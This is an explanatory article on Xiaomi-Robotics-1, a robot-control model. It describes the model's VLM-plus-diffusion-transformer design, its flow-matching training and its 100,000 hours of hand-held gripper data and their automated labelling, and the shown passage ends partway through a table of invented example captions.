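# Xiaomi-Robotics-1: model design and training recipe

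## What Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is and the ideas behind it

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a neural network that controls robots. It takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements for a robot's arms, grippers, waist and wheeled base. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi introduced it on 16 July 2026. Guo, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), of Xiaomi's robotics team, described its design and training in the technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. The main version has about 5 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The team also built versions with about 2.6 billion and 10.5 billion parameters.

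Suppose a wheeled robot is in the hallway of a home where Xiaomi has never recorded data. Someone types an instruction to move the shoes from the floor into the cabinet. The model uses camera images to compute a short movement, the robot carries it out, and the cycle repeats with new images until the shoes are put away. Nobody has written rules for this cabinet or trained the model further in this home.

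Guo and colleagues tested the model in this way on four household tasks: storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. A 5-billion-parameter version, trained on a fifth of the full hand-held gripper data, succeeded with the shoes in 75% of its attempts. Xiaomi calls the model usable "out of the box" on the basis of these tests, in which the homes and objects were new to the model but all four tasks appeared in its training data. On the project page, Xiaomi (2026) lists sorting a shoe cabinet among the jobs it recorded in real homes. For chores missing from the robot data, such as refilling a printer, the team trained the model further on a few hours of demonstrations.

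### Transformers, tokens and attention

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 consists of two transformers. A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current chatbots. It handles its input as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, or a small patch of an image. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (36 in the 5-billion-parameter model).

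Inside each layer, tokens exchange information through a calculation called attention. For every token the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then adds up the values in proportion to those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, and with d for the length of a key, the whole step is

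$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where softmax is the function that turns the matches into weights. Through this step the token for "shoes" in the instruction can take up information from the patches of the image where shoes appear. Programmers do not specify such links. They emerge as training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values.

### From describing a scene to acting in it

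A vision-language model (VLM) is a transformer trained on images and text together. Given a photograph of a hallway, it can name the objects and answer questions about them. Xiaomi used an existing VLM, Qwen3-VL from Alibaba's Qwen team, as the larger of its two transformers, so the robotics team did not have to teach a network what a cabinet looks like or how to tell which shoe is on the left. However, a VLM outputs text. It can describe how to open a cabinet door but cannot supply the sequence of positions a gripper must move through.

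A vision-language-action model (VLA) adds that missing output. Roboticists call a network that chooses a robot's actions a policy, and they write it as a probability. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, the policy is

$$\pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}_{t:t+H} \mid \mathbf{o}_t, l)$$

Here o is what the robot observes at time t, l is the instruction, θ stands for the parameters, and a is the series of actions from time t to t+H. Training adjusts θ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, so the model learns to imitate what a person did in a similar situation. The objective does not reward it for finishing the task.

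The series of actions is an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the model predicts together. Chunks are practical because a network with billions of parameters takes time to make each prediction, and a robot that waited for a new one before every small motion would move haltingly.

An arm can be out of view or half hidden behind a door, so pictures do not always show where the robot's body is. The model therefore also receives the proprioceptive state, the robot's own reading of its position, such as where its arms and grippers are. The smaller transformer combines this reading with what the VLM computes from the pictures and the instruction. It generates the movements by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them step by step towards a usable action chunk.

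Whether a movement is usable depends on the embodiment, which is the physical form of a robot or recording device (its arms, grippers, base and cameras). A command that closes one robot's gripper around a shoe may leave another robot's gripper a few centimetres away from it. Recordings from one machine are therefore hard to reuse on another, so the total hours recorded overstate how much data is usable for any one robot.

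### The shortage of robot data

Language models have improved in a fairly regular way as developers increased training data, model size and computing power, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots* points out that developers of language models can draw on much of the public internet, whereas few usable recordings of robot movement exist. A video of someone tidying a hallway shows what happened but doesn't record the exact path and grip of each hand. Xiaomi regards the scarcity of usable recordings as the main obstacle to scaling up robot models.

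The standard source of robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a physical robot remotely through a task while a computer records the camera images and the movements. The data is accurate because it records movements that a real robot carried out, but collecting it is slow and expensive. Each hour of data occupies an operator and a robot for at least an hour. Operators also have to repeat failed attempts and keep the equipment running, according to the journalist 三北 (2026) in *小米扔深水炸弹*. The data for a given task also changes with the robot arm and the position of its camera.

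Buying more robots would speed up data collection but would not necessarily make the data more varied. Guo and colleagues describe teleoperated data as highly redundant, with recordings clustered on a small range of tasks and places. A model learns little about handling shoes in an unfamiliar hallway from yet another recording of a cup on the same laboratory table. The comparison with language models is therefore about the variety of data as much as the amount.

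Xiaomi collected most of its data without robots. People took hand-held grippers fitted with cameras into homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoor spaces and used them to manipulate objects. The grippers follow a design called the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). Xiaomi says the data covers more than 1,700 scenarios.

Recording with a handheld gripper removes the need for a robot at every site, so many people can record at once, including in places where nobody would install a robot. Each hour of data still takes as much human recording time as it would by teleoperating a robot. Someone who recorded for 2,000 hours a year would need fifty years to produce 100,000 hours with either method. Guo and colleagues give no cost per hour for either one, so it is unclear how much money the gripper saves.

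Other groups have tried to get around the shortage in different ways. Some convert first-person video of human hands into robot data. Nvidia wants to generate synthetic training data, which would replace the data problem with a computing problem. The Chinese research institute BAAI trained a model called Orca on 125,000 hours of video without any action labels. According to The Decoder, Orca matched a specialised robot model, π0.5, on five manipulation tasks. Five tasks are limited evidence for a general conclusion, but the result leaves open whether a robot model needs exact records of movement on the scale that Xiaomi collected them.

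### The recipe in outline

Xiaomi first pre-trains the model on over 100,000 hours of movements recorded with hand-held grippers, with an automatically written description of what changes in each clip. Post-training uses about 10,000 hours of data: over 7,200 hours from Xiaomi's own robots, over 1,000 hours of gripper recordings with written instructions, and the rest from public robot datasets. A team can then fine-tune the model on demonstrations of a new task. Xiaomi's low-data tests used less than ten hours of demonstrations per task on average.

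The order of the training stages comes from language models, which developers train first on a broad range of text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen set that teaches them to follow requests. Xiaomi uses "pre-training" for the stage at which the network learns to produce movements, although Qwen3-VL had already been trained on images and text before Xiaomi added any gripper recordings.

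The training recipe depends on skills carrying over from a gripper in a human hand to one on a robot arm. A robot's arm has a different reach and different joints from a person's, and a description of how a scene changes is worded differently from a command. Post-training has to adapt the model to both differences with about a tenth as much data. Guo and colleagues compared a model that went through the gripper stage with one that went straight from Qwen3-VL to post-training. If the skills did not carry over, the two would do about equally well, but the model that skipped the gripper stage failed completely at storing shoes.

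### Where the model comes from

Researchers were building robot policies on top of VLMs before Xiaomi's project. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 produced robot actions as a string of tokens, just as it produced words. That made it easy to reuse a VLM, but it forced smooth motion into a limited set of discrete steps. In 2024, π0, from the American company Physical Intelligence, instead joined a VLM to a separate action generator trained by flow matching to produce continuous movement. Its 2025 successor, π0.5, kept this pairing and was designed to work in homes that were not in the training data.

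Xiaomi-Robotics-1 belongs to the same line of models. Guo and colleagues adopted π0's way of choosing noise levels during training and compared their model with π0.5 in their own tests. Xiaomi's previous model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, was also a VLA, but its pre-training relied on robot recordings. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 differs from π0 and π0.5 less in its broad layout than in its data source and research question. Its developers wanted to find out how far performance rises as the data and the network grow.

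World-action models, a competing family of robot models, start from video generators instead of VLMs. They predict how the scene will soon look and use that prediction to help generate the robot's movements. Xiaomi chose a VLM, prioritising knowledge of objects and language over explicitly predicting future camera images.

### What Xiaomi released

On 16 July, Xiaomi said it would fully open the model's code and weights (its trained parameters) in the near future, according to 每日经济新闻's *小米发布具身基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Guo and colleagues also promised to release code and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights.

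Xiaomi announced on 5 August that the model was open source. The release covers the whole process from post-training on real robots to deployment and includes code for the benchmark evaluations, according to 凤凰网科技's *小米具身基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1正式开源，基于超10万小时训练数据* (2026). TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes the same contents and links to GitHub and to Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights. Neither outlet specifies which of the three model sizes Xiaomi published, or under what licence. A company would need to know both before building a commercial product on the model.

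In July, Xiaomi promised to release code and weights, but not data. The contents it listed in August begin at post-training and do not include the 100,000 hours of gripper recordings, the software that labelled them or the pre-training code. An outside team can use the trained weights to adapt the model to its own robot and run it. But it would have to collect a comparable dataset to repeat the pre-training or independently check how much the gripper data contributed.

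## How the model turns images and an instruction into robot movements

For each prediction, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 takes the current camera images and an instruction, such as "put the shoes in the cabinet". The VLM, Qwen3-VL, processes both, and the model stores the keys and values from the VLM's layers in a key-value (KV) cache. The smaller transformer, a diffusion transformer (DiT), then turns random noise into an action chunk. The DiT combines the cache with the robot's proprioceptive state and runs five times, changing the noise a little each time until it forms a movement that suits the scene.

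### From images and words to a KV cache

Qwen3-VL combines the image and instruction tokens into one sequence. In the 5-billion-parameter model, each token is a list of 2,560 numbers, which changes from layer to layer as attention mixes in information from other tokens. In the early layers, the token for a patch showing part of a shoe may encode little more than colour and edges. In later layers, its keys and values can also encode that the object is a shoe beside a cabinet.

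Qwen3-VL runs once for each chunk of actions, because the DiT uses its keys and values rather than a written answer. A chatbot built on Qwen3-VL has to run the network again for every token it writes, and RT-2 generated its actions the same way. The larger the chunk, the more runs this design saves. If a chunk covered 30 moments with 20 numbers for each (an invented example, since Xiaomi does not give the real size), the DiT would adjust all 600 numbers together in each of its five runs.

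The formula for the policy includes no observations before the current one, so the model has no record of earlier images. A robot that has looked into a cabinet and turned away has no stored picture of what was inside. Guo and colleagues saw the effect on RoboDojo, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, where they ran the model without past observations. On the tasks that require memory, it scored 7.81, below the 13.37 of Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which has an explicit memory, but above the other eight models in the comparison.

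### Two networks that meet in attention

The VLM and the DiT form a Mixture-of-Transformers, a layout that Liang, Yu, Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024 for models that handle several kinds of data. An ordinary transformer processes every token with the same weights, but a Mixture-of-Transformers has separate weights for each kind of token, both for computing queries, keys and values and for the other calculations in a layer. Different kinds of token exchange information only in the attention step.

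In Xiaomi-Robotics-1, image and instruction tokens pass through Qwen3-VL's weights. The robot's state and the unfinished action chunk pass through the DiT's. Within a DiT layer, each token compares its query with the keys in the VLM's cache as well as with the keys of the other DiT tokens. With semicolons for stacking one table on top of another, the attention step from the previous section becomes

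$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_{\text{DiT}}\,[K_{\text{VLM}};K_{\text{DiT}}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_{\text{VLM}};V_{\text{DiT}}]$$

In this way, if part of the chunk moves the gripper towards a shoe, that part can use information from the image patches where the shoe appears.

Information flows only from the VLM to the DiT. The noisy chunk changes after each of the DiT's five runs, but the images and instruction stay the same, so every run can reuse the VLM's cached keys and values. If the VLM's tokens also attended to the chunk, their keys and values would change with it, and the VLM, which is the larger network, would have to run five times per prediction.

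The separation also partly protects what Qwen3-VL learned before Xiaomi used it. Qwen3-VL was already good at describing pictures, but the data it learned from was very different from a table of joint or gripper positions. Movements have their own weights, so the VLM's layers do not have to handle both pictures and movements. The protection is only partial because Xiaomi continues to train the VLM, and during training the VLM also predicts actions itself, using extra tokens that the DiT cannot attend to.

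Guo and colleagues train the two networks together but do not specify whether the DiT's errors also change the VLM's parameters through the cache. A team rebuilding the model would have to decide this. Letting the errors through would adapt the VLM's keys and values to predicting movements, but it would also expose the VLM to errors from a network that starts out untrained on movement.

### Three model sizes

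In all three versions of the model, the DiT has as many layers as the VLM. The hidden size is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network.

| Version | Layers in each network | VLM hidden size | VLM parameters | DiT hidden size | DiT parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 28 | 2,048 | 2.1 billion | 1,024 | 470 million | 2.6 billion |
| 5B | 36 | 2,560 | 4.4 billion | 1,024 | 604 million | 5.1 billion |
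| 10B | 36 | 4,096 | 8.8 billion | 2,048 | 1.5 billion | 10.5 billion |

The VLM and the DiT have the same number of layers because, if the two networks are connected through attention at every layer, each DiT layer needs a VLM layer to supply its keys and values. The DiT can then use the VLM's early layers, which tend to keep more visual detail, and its later ones, which combine more information about objects and language. Unequal depths can also work, since the DiT in Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had only 16 layers.

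The hidden sizes can differ because attention compares queries with keys, and only those two need the same length. Each network's own weights convert its tokens to that length. Guo and colleagues chose the smaller hidden size for the DiT so that the trained model runs faster.

A narrow DiT saves computation because the DiT runs five times for each pass through the VLM. A transformer performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so five runs of the 604-million-parameter DiT take about 6 billion operations per token, compared with about 9 billion for one pass through the 4.4-billion-parameter VLM. Five runs of a DiT as large as the VLM would take about 44 billion. This rough estimate leaves out the computation for attending to the cache and does not account for the number of tokens in each network, which Xiaomi does not give.

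The table also shows that the model is scaled up differently at each step. From 2B to 5B, the VLM more than doubles in size, while the DiT keeps the same hidden size and about 16.8 million parameters per layer but gains eight layers. From 5B to 10B, the number of layers stays at 36 and both networks become wider. Comparing the three versions therefore cannot separate the benefit of a larger VLM from that of a larger DiT.

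### Learning to turn noise into movement

The DiT learns by flow matching. Training starts with a recorded action chunk, **a**, and a chunk of the same shape filled with random numbers, **ε**. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. A number τ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the two are mixed:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{a}}^{\tau} = \tau\,\mathbf{a} + (1-\tau)\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

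The mixture is pure noise at τ = 0 and the recorded movement at τ = 1. In between, it lies on the straight line that joins them. Guo and colleagues call τ the flow-matching timestep, but it is separate from physical time, which is written t. The computer takes τ from 0 to 1 before the robot carries out the chunk.

The DiT has to learn which way to move along this line. Differentiating the mixture with respect to τ gives the direction:

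$$\frac{d\tilde{\mathbf{a}}^{\tau}}{d\tau} = \mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

This difference is the target velocity. It describes how fast the numbers in the chunk should change as τ increases, not how fast the arm should move. Training compares the target with the DiT's output, **v**, and squares the difference:

$$L_{\text{Flow}} = \left\lVert \mathbf{v}_\theta(\mathbf{o}_t, l, \mathbf{s}_t, \tilde{\mathbf{a}}^{\tau}, \tau) - (\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\epsilon}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

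Here **s** is the robot's proprioceptive state. The double bars with the small 2s mean squaring the error in every entry of the chunk and adding up the results.

For example, a chunk might consist of one number, with a recorded value of 0.8, a random value of −0.4 and a τ of 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the target velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the DiT outputs 0.9, it is off by 0.3 and the loss is 0.09. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the output for a similar input would be closer to 1.2.

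The DiT receives the mixture, −0.1, but not the recorded value or the noise that produced it. With the recorded value, 0.8, it could compute the velocity exactly, as (0.8 − (−0.1)) / (1 − 0.25) = 1.2. Without it, the DiT has to infer the likely movement from the images, the instruction and the robot's state, so learning to remove noise also teaches it how to act. When several recorded movements fit the same input, the squared loss is smallest if the DiT outputs the average of their velocities.

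Every such exercise needs the VLM's cache, and the VLM takes more compute to run than the DiT. Guo and colleagues therefore draw four values of τ for each training sample and process the four resulting chunks in one DiT pass, using the same cache. Counting parameters alone, four separate exercises with the 5B model would take as much compute per token as a pass through 4 × (4.4 + 0.6) = 20 billion parameters. Sharing the VLM pass reduces that to 4.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 6.8 billion, about a third. The four exercises use the same scene and the same recorded movement, so they make better use of each recording but don't add variety.

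### Choosing how much noise to train on

Training could draw τ evenly between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues instead follow π0 and draw noisier mixtures more often:

$$u \sim \text{Beta}(1.5,\,1), \qquad \tau = 0.999\,(1-u)$$

The Beta distribution covers numbers between 0 and 1, and its two settings determine its shape. With settings of 1.5 and 1, the probability that u falls below some value x is x to the power 1.5, so large values of u are more common than small ones. A large u means a small τ and hence more noise. The noisier half of the range, where τ is below 0.5, corresponds to u above about 0.4995. Its share of the draws is

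$$1-0.4995^{1.5}\approx 0.65$$

An even draw would put 50% of the draws in each half of the range. The noisiest quarter receives about 35% of the draws and the cleanest quarter about 12%.

At low values of τ, the mixture holds little information about the recorded movement, so the DiT must derive the movement almost entirely from the scene and the instruction, as it must in an unfamiliar hallway. At high values, the mixture already resembles the recorded movement and needs only small corrections. Drawing low values more often therefore gives the model more training on the harder cases. This makes the choice plausible, but Guo and colleagues don't compare it with drawing τ uniformly, so the size of the benefit in this model is unknown.

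The factor 0.999 keeps τ slightly below 1, where the mixture would contain no noise. Omitting τ = 1 does no harm because the finished model uses the DiT only at τ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. About 9% of the training draws are above 0.8, compared with 20% if τ were drawn uniformly.

### Telling the DiT how much noise remains

The DiT needs τ as well as the mixture, because the same mixture can require different corrections at different stages. For example, a value of −0.3 may be almost pure noise early on but close to its final value later.

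Xiaomi supplies τ through adaptive layer normalization (adaLN), which Peebles and Xie used in their 2023 work on diffusion transformers for images. A normalization layer keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. In its usual form it subtracts the mean μ of a token's list of numbers, **h**, and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. In an ordinary network the scale and shift stay fixed after training. In the adaptive version a small calculation produces them from τ:

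$$\text{adaLN}(\mathbf{h},\tau)=\gamma(\tau)\odot\frac{\mathbf{h}-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta(\tau)$$

Here γ is the scale, β is the shift, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Changing τ thus changes the calculation throughout the DiT. The layers can amplify features that help choose a general direction at one noise level and features that help refine a grip at another. Guo and colleagues took this mechanism from the team's previous model, described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo, He and colleagues, 2026).

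### Five steps from noise to an action chunk

Once training is over there is no recorded movement to mix in. The model fills a chunk with random numbers, sets τ to 0 and asks the DiT for a velocity. It multiplies the velocity by 0.2, adds the result to the chunk and increases τ by 0.2. After five rounds τ has reached 1 and the chunk is ready. Mathematicians call this procedure Euler integration:

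$$\mathbf{a}^{\tau+0.2} = \mathbf{a}^{\tau} + 0.2\,\mathbf{v}_\theta(\mathbf{o}_t, l, \mathbf{s}_t, \mathbf{a}^{\tau}, \tau)$$

In another example of a chunk with one number, the number is the sideways position of a gripper reaching for a shoe. The random starting value is −0.4, and every recorded person in this situation moved to 0.8, so the ideal velocity is 1.2 at every step. Each step has length 0.2 and adds 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, which takes the value through −0.16, 0.08, 0.32 and 0.56 to 0.80. In this idealized case, one step of length 1 would give the same answer, because −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8.

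Real recordings are less uniform. Suppose that a boot stands in front of the shoe. Half of the recorded people went round it on the left, at −0.8, and the other half on the right, at 0.8. A DiT with the lowest possible loss would output the average velocity over the two routes, weighted by how likely each one is given the current value. For a current value x, that velocity is

$$v(x,\tau)=\frac{m-x}{1-\tau}, \qquad m = 0.8\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{0.8\,x\,\tau}{(1-\tau)^2}\right)$$

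where m is the weighted average of the two destinations and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. At τ = 0 the current value is pure noise and says nothing about the route, so m is 0, midway between left and right. As τ grows, a negative value becomes stronger evidence for the left-hand route, and m moves towards −0.8.

The table follows both cases from the same starting value of −0.4.

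| τ at start of step | One route: velocity | One route: new value | Two routes: velocity | Two routes: new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.20 | −0.16 | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 0.32 | −0.26 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.13 | −0.23 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.56 | −0.62 | −0.35 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −2.23 | −0.80 |

With two routes, the value first moves towards the middle, then turns back to the left when its velocity changes sign between the third and fourth steps. A single step of length 1 would keep the initial velocity of 0.40 and finish at 0, sending the gripper into the boot. Two steps of 0.5 would end at about −0.25, still between the routes. Five steps are enough to reach a movement that people made.

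The example also shows that the DiT needs to know τ, because the direction in which a value should move can depend on it. For a value of −0.3, the ideal velocity is 0.30 when τ is 0.2 and −2.50 when τ is 0.8.

A negative random start leads the gripper along the left route, and a positive one leads it along the right. Two attempts from the same position with the same images can therefore produce different movements, and both can be correct. A network trained on the squared error to output the chunk directly would minimize its error by always outputting the average of the two routes, which is 0.

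In a real chunk, the DiT handles many numbers and only approximates the ideal velocity. If the images and the instruction leave just one sensible movement, the path from noise to action will be nearly straight, and five steps may be more than the model needs. If several movements are possible, the path can bend sharply, and assuming a constant velocity within each step introduces an error. Halving the step size roughly halves that error once the steps are small, but it doubles the number of DiT runs. Guo and colleagues give no results for other numbers of steps, so it is unclear how close five is to the best compromise.

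### Settings missing from the technical report

The technical report by Guo and colleagues describes the networks and the training loss in detail, but does not give the length of the action chunk, the image resolution, the number of cameras or the inference latency (the time the model takes to compute a chunk). A team would need to know all four to run the model on a robot, and Xiaomi's project page does not give them either.

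The chunk length, H, limits how long the robot can move on the basis of one set of images. At 30 commands per second, for example, a chunk of 30 actions would last one second. A longer chunk gives the model more time to compute the next one, but the robot may be acting on older information, for example if a shoe slips out of the gripper halfway through. The report doesn't give the number of commands per second, so a chunk's duration can't be calculated from H alone.

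Image resolution and the number of cameras determine how many image tokens enter Qwen3-VL. Doubling both the height and width of an image quadruples the number of patches if the patch size stays the same. More patches preserve small details, such as the edge of a sheet of paper, but they also lengthen the VLM's pass and enlarge the cache, which the DiT attends to five times. The pre-training recordings come from hand-held grippers and from egocentric cameras, which film from the point of view of the person doing the task.

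Latency depends on the hardware as well as the model. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the weights of the 5B version take up about 10 gigabytes and those of the 10B version about 21 gigabytes, not counting any cache. These figures indicate how much memory a computer needs but not how quickly it will respond. Xiaomi's project page for its previous model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, gives inference latency as the reason for asynchronous execution, in which the robot keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk. Cai and colleagues reported smooth real-time execution with that model, but their result may not hold for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, whose DiT has more than twice as many layers.

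A team can look for the missing settings in the deployment and benchmark code that Xiaomi released in August, according to TechNode. Code that runs the model has to specify the shape of the action chunk and how images are prepared, so its configuration files are a better guide to those settings than the technical report. The team would still need to check which task and robot each configuration is for, because settings for a one-armed robot in a simulated kitchen may not match those Xiaomi used in real homes. The team can measure latency by timing the VLM pass and the five DiT runs on the computer that will control the robot.

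## Collecting and labelling 100,000 hours of hand-held gripper data

The DiT learns from recorded movements, each of which must be paired with images and matching text. Xiaomi obtained the movements and images from people using hand-held grippers and used a VLM to write the text. Both methods are fast enough for 100,000 hours of data, but both can introduce errors.

### How a UMI gripper records a demonstration

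*Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the type of gripper that Xiaomi used. It is 3D-printed and has two soft fingers that close when a person squeezes a trigger. Its only sensor is a GoPro camera near the wrist. The gripper's materials cost $73, and the camera and its accessories cost $298.

A fisheye lens gives the camera a 155-degree view, so a recording of someone putting away a shoe shows the fingers, the shoe and much of the cabinet. With a narrower lens, an object this close to the camera would hide most of the scene. When Chi and colleagues cropped the images to 69 degrees, a robot trained on them placed a cup correctly on its saucer in 11 of 20 attempts, compared with 20 of 20 for the full view. They also fitted a mirror on each side of the gripper, which shows the scene from another angle in the same image and gives the network a cue to distance.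 Without the mirrors, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, but this difference is too small to show that the mirrors help.

Software then works out the gripper's path from the video by simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). It tracks distinctive points, such as the corner of a cabinet, from frame to frame and calculates the camera's position from how they shift. Video from a single camera cannot determine scale, because a short movement past a doll's house looks the same as a long one past a real house. The GoPro's accelerometer and gyroscope provide the scale and keep the tracking going when the image briefly blurs.

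In each new place, the person first moves the gripper around for about a minute so that the software can build a map, which later recordings there reuse. When the person holds a gripper in each hand, the shared map also gives the position of one gripper relative to the other. Chi and colleagues found that two robot arms folded a sweater successfully in 14 of 20 attempts with this information and in 6 of 20 without it.

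Printed markers on the fingers let the software measure how far the gripper is open. Because the fingers are soft and bend around an object, the measured width also partly reflects how hard the person squeezed. For each moment, the finished recording contains an image, the gripper's position and orientation, and its opening width.

### Why the recording can train a robot

Chi and colleagues put the same fingers and the same camera on a robot's wrist, in the same arrangement as on the hand-held gripper. The robot's camera images then look almost identical to those in the training data. The path needs more care, because a position on a map of someone's hallway means nothing to a robot in another home. They therefore describe each future position relative to where the gripper is now. If T is the gripper's pose (its position and orientation, written as a matrix), the action for a moment i steps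 ahead is

$$\mathbf{a}_{t+i} = T_t^{-1}\,T_{t+i}$$

For example, if a gripper moves from 120 to 135 centimetres along the hallway, in the direction its fingers point, the action is "15 centimetres forward". A robot can carry out that action from wherever its own gripper is.

The relative form also removes one kind of tracking error. Suppose that the whole map is shifted or rotated by some fixed amount G. Both poses then contain the same error, and it cancels:

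$$(G\,T_t)^{-1}(G\,T_{t+i}) = T_t^{-1}\,G^{-1}G\,T_{t+i} = T_t^{-1}\,T_{t+i}$$

Errors that change during the movement do not cancel. In the cup task, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts with relative paths. It succeeded in only 5 with absolute positions, probably because the map and the robot's coordinates did not line up exactly. It succeeded in 16 when each step was described relative to the one before, a method that adds up the small errors of all the steps. Guo and colleagues also use poses relative to the current one, for both robots and hand-held grippers.

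The policy trained for the cup task also succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts on a second type of robot arm. Both failures occurred because a joint reached its limit. In a larger test, three people recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations at 30 locations in 12 person-hours. A robot trained on them succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts in two new places, while a robot trained only on laboratory recordings never succeeded there. The test covered one task, but it supports Xiaomi's decision to record in many places.

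The gripper also collects demonstrations faster than some kinds of teleoperation. On the cup task, Chi and colleagues found it more than three times as fast as steering a robot with a space mouse, a knob that moves in six directions. They did not compare it with faster controls, such as a second arm that the operator moves by hand. The gripper was about half as fast as a bare hand, partly because it is bulky and weighs 780 grams. *YUBI* (2026) describes a gripper for large-scale recording that weighs about 319 grams with its tracking device and tires the wrist less.

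### Xiaomi's additions and the missing hardware details

Xiaomi used egocentric cameras alongside the grippers. A camera on a gripper moves with every reach, and the object in the fingers often blocks its view. A camera at head height gives a steadier picture of the room and can show both hands at once. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a paper from the company Simple AI, also uses head cameras to track a marker on each hand, which gives the hands' relative position without a shared map. Its labelling software combines the head and hand views because an object hidden in one may be visible in the other.

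It is unclear whether Xiaomi uses its egocentric cameras for either purpose. Guo and colleagues do not report the gripper or camera model, the tracking method or its accuracy, the frame rate, or how they synchronised the cameras. These details matter because devices called UMI differ considerably. *RDT2* (2026), for example, describes a hand-held device with infrared trackers and a rigid copy of the gripper on the robot. Such trackers need base stations at each site, according to *HiFi-UMI*, so they are less convenient for recording in hundreds of homes.

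### What the 100,000 hours contain

According to a Xiaomi chart that The Decoder reproduced, the 100,000 hours of data consist of 2.4 million episodes (continuous recordings) covering 1,700 scenarios and more than 260 tasks. Episodes therefore last 2.5 minutes on average, much longer than in other gripper datasets. *FastUMI‑100K* (2025) describes a dataset of over 100,000 recordings, and *UMI-Bridge* (2026) uses a smaller one of five two-handed tasks.

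| Dataset | Hours | Episodes | Average episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 pre-training | over 100,000 | 2.4 million | 150 seconds |
| HiFi-UMI | over 20,000 | over 4.3 million | about 17 seconds |
| FastUMI-100K | 600 | over 100,000 | about 22 seconds |
| UMI-Bridge | 135 | 28,085 | about 17 seconds |

HiFi-UMI has a fifth of the hours of Xiaomi's corpus but more episodes, because its episodes average 17 seconds and Xiaomi's average two and a half minutes. Episode length also affects labelling. A person can pick up a shoe and put it away in 17 seconds, and a single sentence can describe that. In two and a half minutes they may put away several pairs, and one sentence for the whole recording would not specify which shoe the model should reach for at a given moment.

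On average, Xiaomi has about 59 hours of recordings per scenario and 385 hours per task. The hours could be spread very unevenly, with thousands for folding clothes and very few for some other task, but Xiaomi publishes no counts for individual tasks. It also does not define a scenario, so the 1,700 scenarios could be separate homes and shops or something narrower, such as rooms in the same building.

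Variety of tasks may matter more than variety of objects. Simple AI pre-trained a model on 4,000 hours of its recordings and tested it on ten new tasks. How much this pre-training helped depended more on whether the recordings included the same kind of physical interaction than on whether they included the same objects.

### Labelling the corpus in two weeks

Robotics teams usually label a recording by having someone watch it, mark where each task begins and ends, and write an instruction for each part. Even at playback speed, labelling Xiaomi's corpus this way would take as many hours of work as recording it. Guo and colleagues automated the labelling in two steps.

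A program first cuts every recording into segments of equal length, regardless of what is happening in them. Qwen3.5-27B, a VLM, then captions each segment, describing how the grippers and the objects they handle change. This model is separate from the Qwen3-VL inside Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and is used only to label the training data.

Cutting video and writing captions use different parts of a computer system, so doing them in turn would leave expensive hardware idle. In Xiaomi's pipeline, CPUs cut the clips and put them in memory, which avoids writing millions of small files to disk and reading them back. Other processes send the clips to the captioning model and keep hundreds of requests open at any time, so the model always has another clip to process.

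Guo and colleagues labelled the corpus in roughly two weeks, an average of about 300 hours of footage per hour. *10万小时训出“开箱即用”机器人基座模型，小米国内率先验证具身智能Scaling Law* (辛, 2026) gives the time as under two weeks.

The length of a segment determines how many captions that requires. Xiaomi does not give the length, but with segments of 10 seconds, for example, the numbers would be

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 3{,}600}{10} = 36 \text{ million captions}, \qquad \frac{36{,}000{,}000}{14 \times 86{,}400} \approx 30 \text{ per second}$$

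Keeping hundreds of requests open makes this rate possible. With 300 open requests, each caption could take 10 seconds and the system would still finish 30 per second. Segments of 5 seconds would double the number of captions, and segments of 30 seconds would cut it to 12 million. The technical report also doesn't give the number of graphics processors, so another team cannot estimate the labelling cost from the two-week duration alone.

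### Descriptions of change and commands

Xiaomi calls these captions state-transition descriptions. They differ from the way people speak to a robot. In one of the human-labelled gripper recordings that Xiaomi uses in post-training, the command is to take a pink pillow from the left of a sofa and place it to the left of another pillow. The table gives invented examples of how a captioning model might describe the same clip if it lasted 30 seconds.

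| Segment | State-transition description (invented) |
|---|---|
| 0–10 seconds | The right gripper moves to the pink pillow at the left end of the sofa and closes on its corner. |
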